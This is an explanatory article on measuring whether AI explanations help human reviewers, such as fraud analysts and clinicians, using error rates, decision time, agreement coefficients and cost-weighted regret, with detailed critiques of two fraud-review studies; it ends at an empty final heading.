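# What to Measure When People Review Model Outputs With AI Explanations: Decision Time, Error Rates and Skewed Labels

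## The review task and the quantities that can be recorded

Many organisations let a machine-learning model decide the easy cases and have people review the doubtful ones. For example, a model may score online payments for fraud risk or hospital scans for signs of disease. The reviewer looks at the case and the score, then decides. The score comes without a reason, so researchers have developed "explainable AI" (XAI) methods to supply one. A user study of such a method tests whether people who see the explanation decide better or faster than people who don't.

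Fraud review is the best-documented example. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at one large online merchant. A model gives every transaction a score from 0 to 1000. Software approves everything under 500, which is 82.1% of transactions, and rejects everything over 617, another 3.2%. Professional analysts review the transactions in between (the "review band"), along with some that the merchant's own rules pick out. An analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and rough location, and the card's history. The analyst then approves the payment, declines it, or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

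Under this arrangement, the analysts review the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. The score and any explanation of it are therefore probably less useful to them than the model's overall performance suggests.

The model works from features, which are single facts about a transaction, such as the time since the last one. An attribution method gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the score up or down. The explanation on the screen lists the six features with the largest numbers, in red if they pushed towards fraud and in green if they pushed away from it. The list adds no new facts about the transaction. At best, it directs the analyst to the right part of a crowded screen or gives them grounds to distrust the score.

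### Why a study needs three arms

An arm is one condition of a study. Suppose a researcher compares analysts who see only the transaction data with analysts who see the data, the score and the six features, and the better-equipped analysts do better. The researcher can't say why, because the score and the features arrived together. An arm in between, with the score but no explanation, splits the gain into two parts:

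total gain = (data plus score − data only) + (data plus score plus explanation − data plus score)

Only the second bracket belongs to the explanation.

Most of the improvement from an explained recommendation can come from the recommendation itself. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. A study without the recommendation-only condition would have reported a 28-point gain from explainable AI, although 22 of those points came with the recommendation alone.

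Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their 27 participants picked the missing panel in visual puzzles, answering each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. The explanation was therefore followed by a one-point drop that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although comparing only the first and last stages would credit it with a gain of almost 12 points. Cohen and colleagues also ran a version with 100 people in separate groups, where nobody committed to an answer beforehand, and explanations added no detectable accuracy there either. That result addresses the concern that the staged design underestimates the benefit of explanations because people who have committed to an answer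 twice won't change it a third time.

People who see explanations sometimes do better than those in the middle arm, who see only the AI's answer. When the same team switched to verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, the middle arm scored 48.5%, while people who also saw a rationale written by a language model scored 72.5%. The group with rationales also beat the AI alone, which was right on 60% of the questions.

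Some researchers still omit the middle arm, in which reviewers see the model's output without an explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, radiologists first rated breast ultrasound images unaided, then received the model's estimate of cancer risk and its explanation together, so any change in their ratings could have come from either. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier experiment in which five anaesthesiologists had to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They note that it compared unaided doctors with doctors who had both the model and its explanations, so it provides no evidence for the explanations themselves.

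A study can also leave out the unaided group. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists who had an unexplained model with radiologists who had an explained one. This chest X-ray experiment isolates the effect of the explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy cases judged correctly, was 79.1% without the explanation and 83.8% with it. But the comparison can't show whether either group did better than it would have done without a model.

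Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, set out the three-arm design for fraud review and asked for at least three stages. Medical researchers have used the same structure. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded images of the retina with no AI, then with the model's predicted class and confidence, then with boxes drawn around the regions that most influenced its prediction. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians went through the equivalent three conditions for insulin doses.

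There are good reasons to use more than three arms. Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo arms, one with explanations that showed features drawn at random and one with explanations that showed useless features, such as the seconds part of the transaction's timestamp. If analysts do as well with those as with genuine explanations, the content of the genuine ones isn't helping them.

Adding arms does not remove order effects, however. In both fraud studies, three analysts completed the stages in sequence, with the explanations last, so practice and fatigue changed along with the arm. Randomly assigning transactions to arms makes the cases comparable but does not remove these differences. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected such an effect in their data, where the analysts seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as the study went on. A researcher with more reviewers would vary the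 order between people or give each person a single arm.

### Real tasks and proxy tasks

The participants' task in each arm matters as much as the number of arms. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by how closely they resemble the real work. In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do their actual task or a shortened version of it. In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal criterion, such as how few features it uses.

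A common simplified task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output, correct or not. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this task. Participants saw a plot of a time series with a heatmap over it, practised on 20 trials with feedback, and then guessed the AI's label on 20 more without feedback. Their score was the share of guesses that matched the AI's label.

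Forward simulation and the analyst's job call for opposite answers when the model is wrong, and those are the cases that justify paying a reviewer. If the model rates a fraudulent transaction as safe, the right answer in forward simulation is "safe", but an analyst who gives that answer lets the fraud through.

Buçinca and colleagues used the same plates of food for two kinds of task, guessing the AI's output and making one's own decision. The explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the guessing task, people scored 64% with either style, and 62% of them preferred the pictures. When people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet where the AI was wrong, people with the pictures were right 63% of the time, against 48% for people with the lists. The guessing task therefore didn't reveal the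 only difference in performance, and most people making their own decisions preferred the style that was less helpful when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that people have to study the explanation to guess an AI's output but can skip it when making their own decision.

The evidence comes from one domain, with online crowd workers and a simulated AI, although the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. It is enough reason not to treat success on a proxy task as evidence about the real task, but it doesn't prove that proxy tasks are always misleading.

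Researchers still use proxies because they require fewer resources. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the fraud analysts had to take time out of their regular work to participate. For their next project, on matching submitted papers to peer reviewers, they began with a proxy task and proxy users. Doshi-Velez and Kim also defend simplified tasks for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. A proxy seems reasonable as a filter before a study of the real task. The rest of this section assumes that participants are doing the real task.

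### Four rates from one table

To score a decision, a researcher needs to know whether the transaction was actually fraudulent. Both fraud studies used past transactions that already had fraud labels. Comparing each approve-or-decline decision with its label places it in one of four cells. Suppose 10 of 100 transactions are fraudulent. Those 10 are the positive cases, because the analyst is looking for fraud, and the other 90 are negative.

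| | Fraudulent (positive) | Legitimate (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst marks as fraud | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Analyst marks as legitimate | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that are positive: 10 of 100, or 10%.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the analyst marks as positive. Here it is 6 of 10, or 60%. Other fields call it recall, sensitivity or hit rate.

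The false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate, is the share of negative cases that the analyst wrongly marks as positive. Here it is 9 of 90, or 10%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which here is 90%.

Accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly, 6 plus 81 out of 100, or 87%.

Precision is the share of cases marked positive that really are positive, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Of the four rates, only precision has a denominator that depends on the analyst. The researcher knows before the study starts that there will be 10 positives and 90 negatives, but not how many cases the analyst will mark as fraud.

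Accuracy follows from the other quantities. Call the prevalence p and the number of cases N. There are pN positive cases, and the analyst gets a share TPR of them right. There are (1 − p)N negative cases, and the analyst gets a share 1 − FPR of them right. Add the correct decisions and divide by N:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

For the table, accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.06 + 0.81 = 0.87. Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on positives and negatives, and the weights do not depend on the analyst. In this example, performance on fraud cases, which are the reason for the job, gets a tenth of the weight.

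Grunau and Linn (2018) use the same formula in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*. In one example, an exercise test for heart disease was given to 350 patients, 227 of whom had the disease. The test detected 137 of those cases and gave false positives for 11 of the 123 patients without the disease, so its TPR was 60.4%, its FPR 8.9% and its accuracy 71.1%. They stress that the prevalence in such a study, here 65%, depends on how the researchers chose the patients. It need not resemble the prevalence in any clinic.

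Reviewer studies involve the same choice. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, for example, physicians received sets of chest X-rays in which collapsed lungs were more common than in the full study cohort.

### Decision time, and the dispute over what to report

Decision time is how long a reviewer takes to decide a case after first seeing it, and researchers usually report the average for each arm. An analyst whose decision time falls from 60 seconds to 50 can review 72 cases an hour instead of 60.

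Escalation complicates the measurement of both decision time and errors, since an escalated case is neither approved nor declined. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated transaction as correctly decided, assuming the senior analyst gets it right, and added ten minutes to its decision time. Another team could reasonably choose differently, so a reported average is hard to interpret without knowing how escalated cases were counted.

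Studies often also collect ratings of confidence, trust or usefulness, which can change even when performance doesn't. In the staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale once the explanation appeared, but accuracy did not change.

Researchers calculate these quantities the same way but disagree about which ones show whether an explanation helped. The analyst in the table missed four frauds and blocked nine honest customers. Jesus and colleagues would report the error rates, accuracy and decision time. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that a missed fraud on a $2,000 order and a blocked $20 order don't cost the merchant the same, so they convert the errors into lost revenue. Someone trained in the psychology of detection would ask whether the explanation made the analyst better at telling fraud from legitimate orders or just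 more willing to flag orders as fraud, because either would raise the TPR. Cohen and colleagues divide the cases by whether the model was right, then count how often people follow correct advice and how often they decide correctly despite wrong advice.

Experimenters also have to choose the mix of cases to show reviewers. Jesus and colleagues made half of their transactions fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the 15% fraud rate that the analysts see at work. The two teams studied the same merchant, three explanation methods and three analysts, but reached different conclusions about how useful the scores and explanations were.

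## The case for error rates plus decision time

Jesus and colleagues consider an explanation worth showing to a reviewer if it makes the reviewer's decisions better or faster. In 2021 they proposed measuring this directly by recording accuracy, TPR, FPR and decision time in each arm of an experiment. Their method remains useful, but their results are weak evidence about newer kinds of explanation, such as text written by a language model, because they tested techniques from 2015 to 2018 on one merchant's model.

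Many researchers at the time judged explanation methods by properties of the explanations, such as fidelity (how closely an explanation matches what the model computes) and robustness (whether similar cases get similar explanations). Jesus and colleagues agree that a good explanation should have these properties, but an explanation can have them without helping anyone decide.

Error rates can be computed from the reviewer's decisions and the true labels with few assumptions, and the researcher doesn't have to put a price on a mistake. A merchant that knows the average cost of a missed fraud and of a blocked customer can apply those costs to the TPR and FPR afterwards, although Amarasinghe and colleagues object that such rates ignore the value of each order.

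Studies should measure decision time as well as error rates. An explanation is supposed to point the analyst to the relevant information, so it might save time without changing any decisions, and a study that measured only errors would miss that benefit. Decision time is not enough by itself either, because analysts can always go faster by guessing.

### Denominators known in advance

Jesus and colleagues prefer accuracy, TPR and FPR to precision because precision is the only one of the four whose denominator the researcher can't fix before the study starts.

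This matters for deciding how many cases to include. Jesus and colleagues wanted to detect differences of 15 percentage points. They accepted a 10% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and a 10% risk of missing a real one. For two arms with true rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each arm:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

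The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the two 10% risks. Suppose the TPR is 35.9% in one arm and 15 points lower, at 20.9%, in another. The formula gives 150 cases per arm, all of which must be frauds because TPR counts only positive cases. If half the transactions are fraudulent, each arm needs 300, the number Jesus and colleagues settled on for each explanation method. At the 15% fraud rate of the analysts' normal work, each arm would need 1,000.

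Medical researchers plan studies of diagnostic tests in the same way. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, for example, treats the number of true positives among a known number of diseased patients as random, and does the same for true negatives among a known number of healthy patients.

To plan a study around precision, the researcher would have to guess how often the analysts will say "fraud", and the guess could easily be wrong. The rates that Jesus and colleagues published imply that analysts who saw the model's score marked only 44 of 196 transactions as fraud, although about half were fraudulent. A researcher who expected them to mark half would have planned for 98 marked cases and got 44. Precision also depends on the class mix, which is why *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against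 calculating it directly from a sample in which the share of positives has been raised to 50%.

The argument works only for past cases with known labels, because in a live trial the researcher wouldn't know the number of frauds in advance either. And a rate isn't important just because its denominator is convenient. A merchant worried about insulting honest customers might care a great deal about precision, even though it is awkward to plan for.

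### The experiment

The three professional analysts were experienced users of the merchant's review system. The transactions dated from November 2019 and came only from the review band, and about half were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 transactions with the data only, then 200 with the data and the model's score. They then reviewed 300 with explanations from each of three methods, with each analyst reviewing 100 per method.

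The model was a variant of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each explanation method splits the model's output among the features in its own way:

- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes thousands of altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original.
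- SHAP, in the version for tree models from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, credits a feature with the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.
- TreeInterpreter, by Ando Saabas, follows the case down each tree and credits each change in expected output to the feature that the tree tests at that point.

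In theory, SHAP should beat TreeInterpreter. Lundberg and colleagues show why with a toy model in which disease risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, TreeInterpreter gives cough 40 points of credit and SHAP gives it 30. The researchers then change the model so that cough adds another 10 points of risk. Cough now matters more, so the new tree tests it first, and its credit should rise. SHAP's credit for cough rises to 35, but TreeInterpreter's falls to 25.

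Jesus and colleagues showed all three kinds of explanation in the same format, so that any difference between them would come from the content. The content did differ, with LIME using only 34 of the model's 111 features across all its explanations, while SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter used 107. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features for the same transaction.

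### The results

| Arm | Planned sample | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Decision time | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.00% | 35.87% | 15.74% | 59.50 s | 0.41 |
| Data plus score | 200 | 51.02% | 25.00% | 19.57% | 44.61 s | −0.02 |
| Data plus score plus LIME | 300 | 58.59% | 27.03% | 10.07% | 50.29 s | 0.53 |
| Data plus score plus TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.52% | 25.55% | 12.67% | 43.03 s | 0.30 |
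| Data plus score plus SHAP | 300 | 59.73% | 31.08% | 12.00% | 45.72 s | 0.15 |

The score made the analysts about 25% faster, from roughly 60 cases an hour to 81, but it also seems to have made them less accurate. With half of the cases fraudulent, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and the analysts with the score were right 51%. They were somewhat more accurate when they also had explanations, but no arm matched their accuracy with the data alone.

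The separate error rates give information that accuracy doesn't. In every arm, the analysts missed at least 64% of the frauds. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in the LIME arm than in the data-only arm. With LIME, the analysts said "fraud" in about 19% of cases instead of 25%, so they caught fewer frauds but also blocked fewer honest customers. A merchant might welcome or regret that change, but couldn't detect it from the drop in accuracy alone.

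The published rates are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. With only the data, the analysts caught 33 of 92 frauds and blocked 17 of 108 legitimate transactions. With the score, they caught 26 of 104 frauds and blocked 18 of 92 legitimate transactions. The counts with the score add up to 196 decisions rather than 200.

Frauds made up 46% of cases in the first arm and 53% in the second. The second arm was harder because the analysts were much better on legitimate transactions than on frauds. If both arms had been half fraudulent, the same TPRs and FPRs would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, reducing the gap from 11 points to just over 7.

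### Which differences passed the tests

Jesus and colleagues compared accuracy, TPR and FPR with chi-squared tests, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. For decision times they used rank-based tests, because a few very slow decisions can distort an average. They also corrected for making many comparisons, since some differences will look large by chance if a researcher tests enough of them.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the arms don't really differ. Researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05. Jesus and colleagues accepted anything below 0.10 because they judged missing a real difference to be as bad as reporting a false one. This is defensible for a small study with busy professionals, but several of the findings depend on it.

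| Comparison | Outcome | p-value | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only vs data plus score | Time | under 0.01 | yes | yes |
| Data only vs data plus score | Accuracy | 0.08 | yes | no |
| Data only vs LIME | Time | 0.0001 | yes | yes |
| Data only vs TreeInterpreter | Time | 0.09 | yes | no |
| LIME vs TreeInterpreter | Time | under 0.01 | yes | yes |
| SHAP vs TreeInterpreter | Time | 0.091 | yes | no |

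Analysts were also significantly faster with SHAP than with the data alone. There were no significant differences in TPR or FPR between any arms, and no explanation arm differed significantly from the score-only arm in accuracy or decision time.

Jesus and colleagues write that analysts took longer with every explainer than with the score alone, but their results show that analysts were 1.6 seconds faster with TreeInterpreter. The p-values for the comparisons with the data-only arm are also surprising. The evidence of a difference is strongest for LIME, the slowest of the three explainers, and weakest for TreeInterpreter, the fastest. A rank test can disagree with the averages in this way, but a mix-up between the names LIME and TreeInterpreter would also explain the order.

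The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the published p-value of 0.08 suggests. A plain chi-squared test on the recovered counts gives about 0.03, so the published value probably includes the correction for multiple comparisons. But that test uses the 11-point gap, which comes partly from the different class mix. A rough test on the 7-point gap gives about 0.08 before any correction, and with the correction it would probably miss even the 0.10 threshold. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that the score made the analysts less accurate. The evidence that it made them faster is much stronger, although every analyst saw the arms in the same order and may have sped up with practice.

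The true positive rate (TPR) fell by almost 11 points when reviewers saw the score, which would matter to any merchant, but the team had designed the study to detect differences of 15 points. The lack of a statistically significant difference therefore isn't evidence that TPR was equal in the two arms.

### Agreement between the analysts

Jesus and colleagues also expected the analysts to agree more often when they had more information. To test this, they gave all three analysts some of the same transactions in every arm and compared their answers. Analysts can agree on a wrong answer, but a merchant has reason to worry if one analyst would approve a customer's payment and another would decline it.

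The simplest measure is the share of pairs of analysts who gave the same answer, averaged over the shared transactions. This was 76.67% with the data alone and 63.33% with the score. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so Jesus and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, set it out, the formula is:

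κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement between pairs of reviewers, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if reviewers answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. With two possible answers, if a share q of all answers is "legitimate", a pair agrees by chance with probability q² + (1 − q)². Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

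In the score arm, 77% of answers were "legitimate", so analysts would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). They agreed 63% of the time, slightly less than chance, which puts kappa just below zero.

Kappa becomes less stable as the answers become more one-sided. Its denominator, 1 − Pₑ, is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. When the answers split evenly, the denominator is 0.5, and a change of one percentage point in observed agreement moves kappa by 0.02. When 95% of answers fall in one class, the denominator is only 0.095, and the same change moves kappa by more than 0.10. Half the cases in the sample here were fraudulent, but the problem still arose because it depends on the mix of answers, and the analysts called most transactions legitimate.

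The same effect occurs in other fields. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* applies the two-person version of kappa to yes-or-no ratings of 60 eyes. The two examiners agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 when the shared ratings were 52 "yes" and 1 "no", but rose to 0.77 when those 53 ratings were rearranged into 27 "yes" and 26 "no".

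*Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* (Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up closer to the fraud study, in which three observers judged, yes or no, whether goats had asymmetrical udders. In one group of 44 goats they agreed 86% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was slightly negative. The observers had trained together until they all gave the same scores, so it would be odd to conclude that they agreed no better than chance.

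Most of the fall in kappa from 0.41 to −0.02 in the fraud study reflects a real drop in observed agreement, which skew then magnified. If the answers in the score arm had been only as skewed as those in the data-only arm, the lower agreement would still have reduced kappa to about 0.07.

The larger problem is how few transactions the analysts shared. With three analysts and two possible answers, either all three agree on a transaction or exactly two do. The smallest set that could produce both published averages is 20 transactions, with unanimous answers on 13 in the data-only arm and 9 in the score arm. If the set was that small, the whole fall in kappa comes from four fewer unanimous answers. The same reasoning gives at least 13 shared transactions per explainer, with unanimous answers on 10 for LIME and 6 for SHAP, which is weak evidence for ranking the explainers by agreement. Jesus and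 colleagues themselves suspected that the small set and the many "legitimate" answers had exaggerated the drop in kappa.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that stays closer to the observed agreement when answers are skewed. For two answers, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), which shrinks as answers become more one-sided. On the fraud data, AC1 would fall from about 0.61 to 0.43, a much smaller drop. In the group of 44 goats, it was 0.84.

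Not everyone accepts AC1 as a fix for kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa, so the two estimate different things. Moons and Vandervieren also cite statisticians who think a low kappa is fair when nearly all the cases are alike, because reviewers have little opportunity to show they can tell cases apart.

It seems best to report the observed agreement, the share of each answer and the number of shared cases next to any such coefficient. Verbal labels are less useful. On one popular scale, 0.41 is "moderate" and anything below zero is "poor", but Moons and Vandervieren point out that its creators based it on personal experience and that it doesn't account for the number of cases, reviewers or possible answers.

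### What the authors concluded

Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts decide more accurately with the data alone but faster with information from the model. They added that explanations recover some, but not all, of the accuracy lost when analysts see the model's score. They also warned against adopting popular explanation methods blindly.

The tests by Jesus and colleagues support the gain in speed, but they support the loss of accuracy only for the score without an explanation, and only at the 0.10 threshold. No explanation arm was significantly less accurate than the data-only arm, so the tests don't support their claim that analysts decide significantly better with the data alone than in the arms with model information. The partial recovery of accuracy wasn't statistically significant either. SHAP's advantage over the bare score was 8.7 points, which would be valuable if real,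 but the study was too small to show whether it was.

Reviewers decided fastest with TreeInterpreter, and the tests found no difference in accuracy between the explainers. SHAP is the better method in theory, so this result is a good argument for measuring outcomes. A researcher who had compared the methods only on consistency would have had no reason to expect faster decisions with TreeInterpreter.

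The analysts also rated each explanation. They were less likely to say that LIME's explanations helped them decide faster, and they were in fact slowest with LIME. Jesus and colleagues attribute LIME's poor ratings to its repetitive explanations. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

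## The case for weighting errors by their cost

An error rate counts every missed fraud equally, whatever the order was worth. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a study should instead score decisions by the measures the employer uses to judge the work. For the merchant in both fraud studies, those are revenue and speed. They released their paper as a preprint in 2022 and published the final version in 2024 at AAAI, an AI conference.

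Errors clearly differ in cost. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) makes this assumption for medical diagnosis. It gives each combination of decision and outcome a fixed value, however the clinician reached the decision, and treats a missed disease as far worse than a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to a user study, where a missed fraud costs the merchant the same amount in every arm. The hard parts are setting the cost of each error and measuring the result precisely enough to compare arms.

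### What changed from the 2021 study

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the merchant, analysts and explanation methods of the 2021 study but made these changes:

- **Class mix.** About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent instead of half.
- **Decisions.** Analysts could escalate a transaction as well as approve or decline it.
- **Main outcome.** Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), a measure of lost revenue, replaced accuracy as the main measure of correctness.
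- **Sample.** Each arm had 500 transactions, compared with 200 or 300 before.
- **Arms.** Two placebo arms showed explanations with random or irrelevant features.
- **Questions.** Analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information in every arm, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

With a 15% fraud rate, each 500-transaction arm had only about 75 frauds, while each of the 2021 study's 200-transaction arms had about 100.

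These changes all came at once, so when the two studies disagree, the results alone are not enough to tell whether the class mix, the escalation option or something else is responsible.

### How PDR prices a decision

PDR is the share of attainable revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. To calculate it, Amarasinghe and colleagues first estimate what the merchant earns from each type of decision, as a multiple of the order's value v. They use four parameters:

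- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future business, so a customer who places a $100 order should bring in another $300 later.
- β = 0.5 is the probability that a blocked customer abandons the purchase instead of paying another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the probability that a blocked customer never comes back.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud. It covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge, possible penalties for a high fraud rate, and the risk that lax checks attract more fraud.

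| Order and decision | Revenue | With these values | Loss compared with the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, approved | (1 + λ)v | 4v | 0 |
| Legitimate, blocked | [(1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ]v | 3.2v | 0.8v |
| Fraudulent, blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudulent, approved | −αv | −3v | 3v |

A blocked customer still brings in 3.2 times the order's value on average, because half of them pay another way and 90% of the future business survives. The loss is the difference from 4, or 0.8. It also equals β + δλ, which is how it appears in the published formula. Adding up the losses and dividing by the attainable revenue gives:

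PDR = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

In the paper, α = −3, which makes sense as revenue. But the formula adds α to the losses, so α should be 3. With −3, each missed fraud would reduce the merchant's regret.

An escalated order adds nothing to PDR because the researchers count it as correctly decided.

### A worked example

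Suppose 100 orders are each worth one unit. At the natural mix, 15 are fraudulent and 85 are legitimate, so perfect decisions would earn 85 × 4 = 340 units.

Analysts who saw the model's score had a TPR of 49.3% and an FPR of 12%. They would therefore miss 7.6 of the 15 frauds, at a cost of 22.8 units, and block 10.2 of the 85 honest customers, at a cost of 8.2 units. The total cost of 31.0 units gives a PDR of 9.1% (31.0 / 340), compared with the published 8.9%. Missed frauds account for almost three quarters of the loss, even though there are fewer of them than blocked honest customers.

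With LIME's explanations, the TPR was 38.7% and the FPR was 8%. At these rates, the analysts would miss 9.2 frauds and block 6.8 honest customers. The missed frauds would lose 27.6 units and the blocked customers 5.4, for a total of 33.0. That gives a PDR of 9.7%, but the published PDR is 11.6%.

The most likely reason for most of this gap is that real orders differ in value. If analysts in the LIME arm missed some expensive frauds, their PDR would be higher than expected from their error rates. In an arm of 500 orders, a single missed fraud worth about twelve times the average order would raise PDR from 9.7% to 11.6%.

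### The results

The third column below repeats the equal-value calculation for every arm, using its published TPR and FPR. The other columns are the published results.

| Arm | PDR | PDR if all orders had equal value | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Precision | Escalated | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 10.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data plus score | 8.9% | 9.1% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
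| Plus SHAP | 9.7% | 10.3% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 10.3% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Plus LIME | 11.6% | 9.7% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Plus random features | 9.0% | 10.1% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Plus irrelevant features | 9.7% | 11.2% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

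LIME has the highest accuracy in the table and also the worst PDR. A researcher who reported only accuracy would have ranked it first.

The table may contain a misprint, however. No single fraud rate makes LIME's TPR consistent with its accuracy, FPR and precision. At a fraud rate of about 15%, a TPR of 34% would fit the other numbers. The printed 38.7% also appears as the TPR in the random-features row, which has a similar inconsistency. A TPR of 34% would bring LIME's equal-value PDR to 10.3%, which would explain part of the gap. The remaining 1.3 points probably come from the order values.

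The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) but lowered PDR by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of error the score reduced. Per 100 orders, analysts with the score blocked 5.7 fewer honest customers but missed almost as many frauds as before. At 0.8 units each, those 5.7 errors are worth 1.3 points of PDR. If the analysts had instead missed 5.7 fewer frauds, accuracy would have risen by the same amount and PDR would have fallen by 5 points.

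This is a good argument against using accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the score had no effect on revenue. A merchant would expect to save some money by blocking fewer honest customers, and the PDR moved in that direction.

The explanations didn't significantly improve PDR or any of the error rates over the score alone. Analysts were also significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the score was useful because it saved time, and that they had no evidence that the explanations were useful. In the 2021 study, by contrast, analysts appeared to lose accuracy with the score and recover some of it with explanations.

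### What the placebo arms add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that these explanations could improve decisions by supplying information. It proves that a perfectly rational reviewer who already has a case's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Real reviewers might still benefit, because an explanation could help them find or use facts they would otherwise overlook.

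The placebo arms test whether the choice of facts matters. The placebo explanations used irrelevant features, such as the number of cents in the price and whether the amount contained a 4, and the researchers randomly marked each feature as pointing towards fraud or away from it. If the genuine explanations helped by directing analysts to the right facts, analysts should have done clearly worse with the placebos.

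Genuine explanations did no better on PDR than random or irrelevant features. Analysts lost 9.0% of attainable revenue with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with genuine explanations. Accuracy was also similar, so the experiment provides no sign that the content of the genuine explanations improved decisions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe the error rates in the placebo arms as similar to those with the score alone, but this is doubtful for the arm with irrelevant features. The TPR was 29.9% in that arm and 49.3% with the score alone, or roughly 22 and 37 frauds caught out of 75. A chi-squared test on those approximate counts gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Irrelevant explanations may therefore have led analysts to miss more fraud, but the analysts reviewed that arm near the end of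 the study, when fatigue or habit could have had the same effect.

The published PDR does not show this drop. It would have been 11.2%, the worst of any arm, if all orders had equal value, but it was 9.7%, so the errors in that arm must have fallen on relatively cheap orders. That should matter to the merchant if analysts deliberately concentrated on expensive orders, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

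### Confidence rose without better decisions

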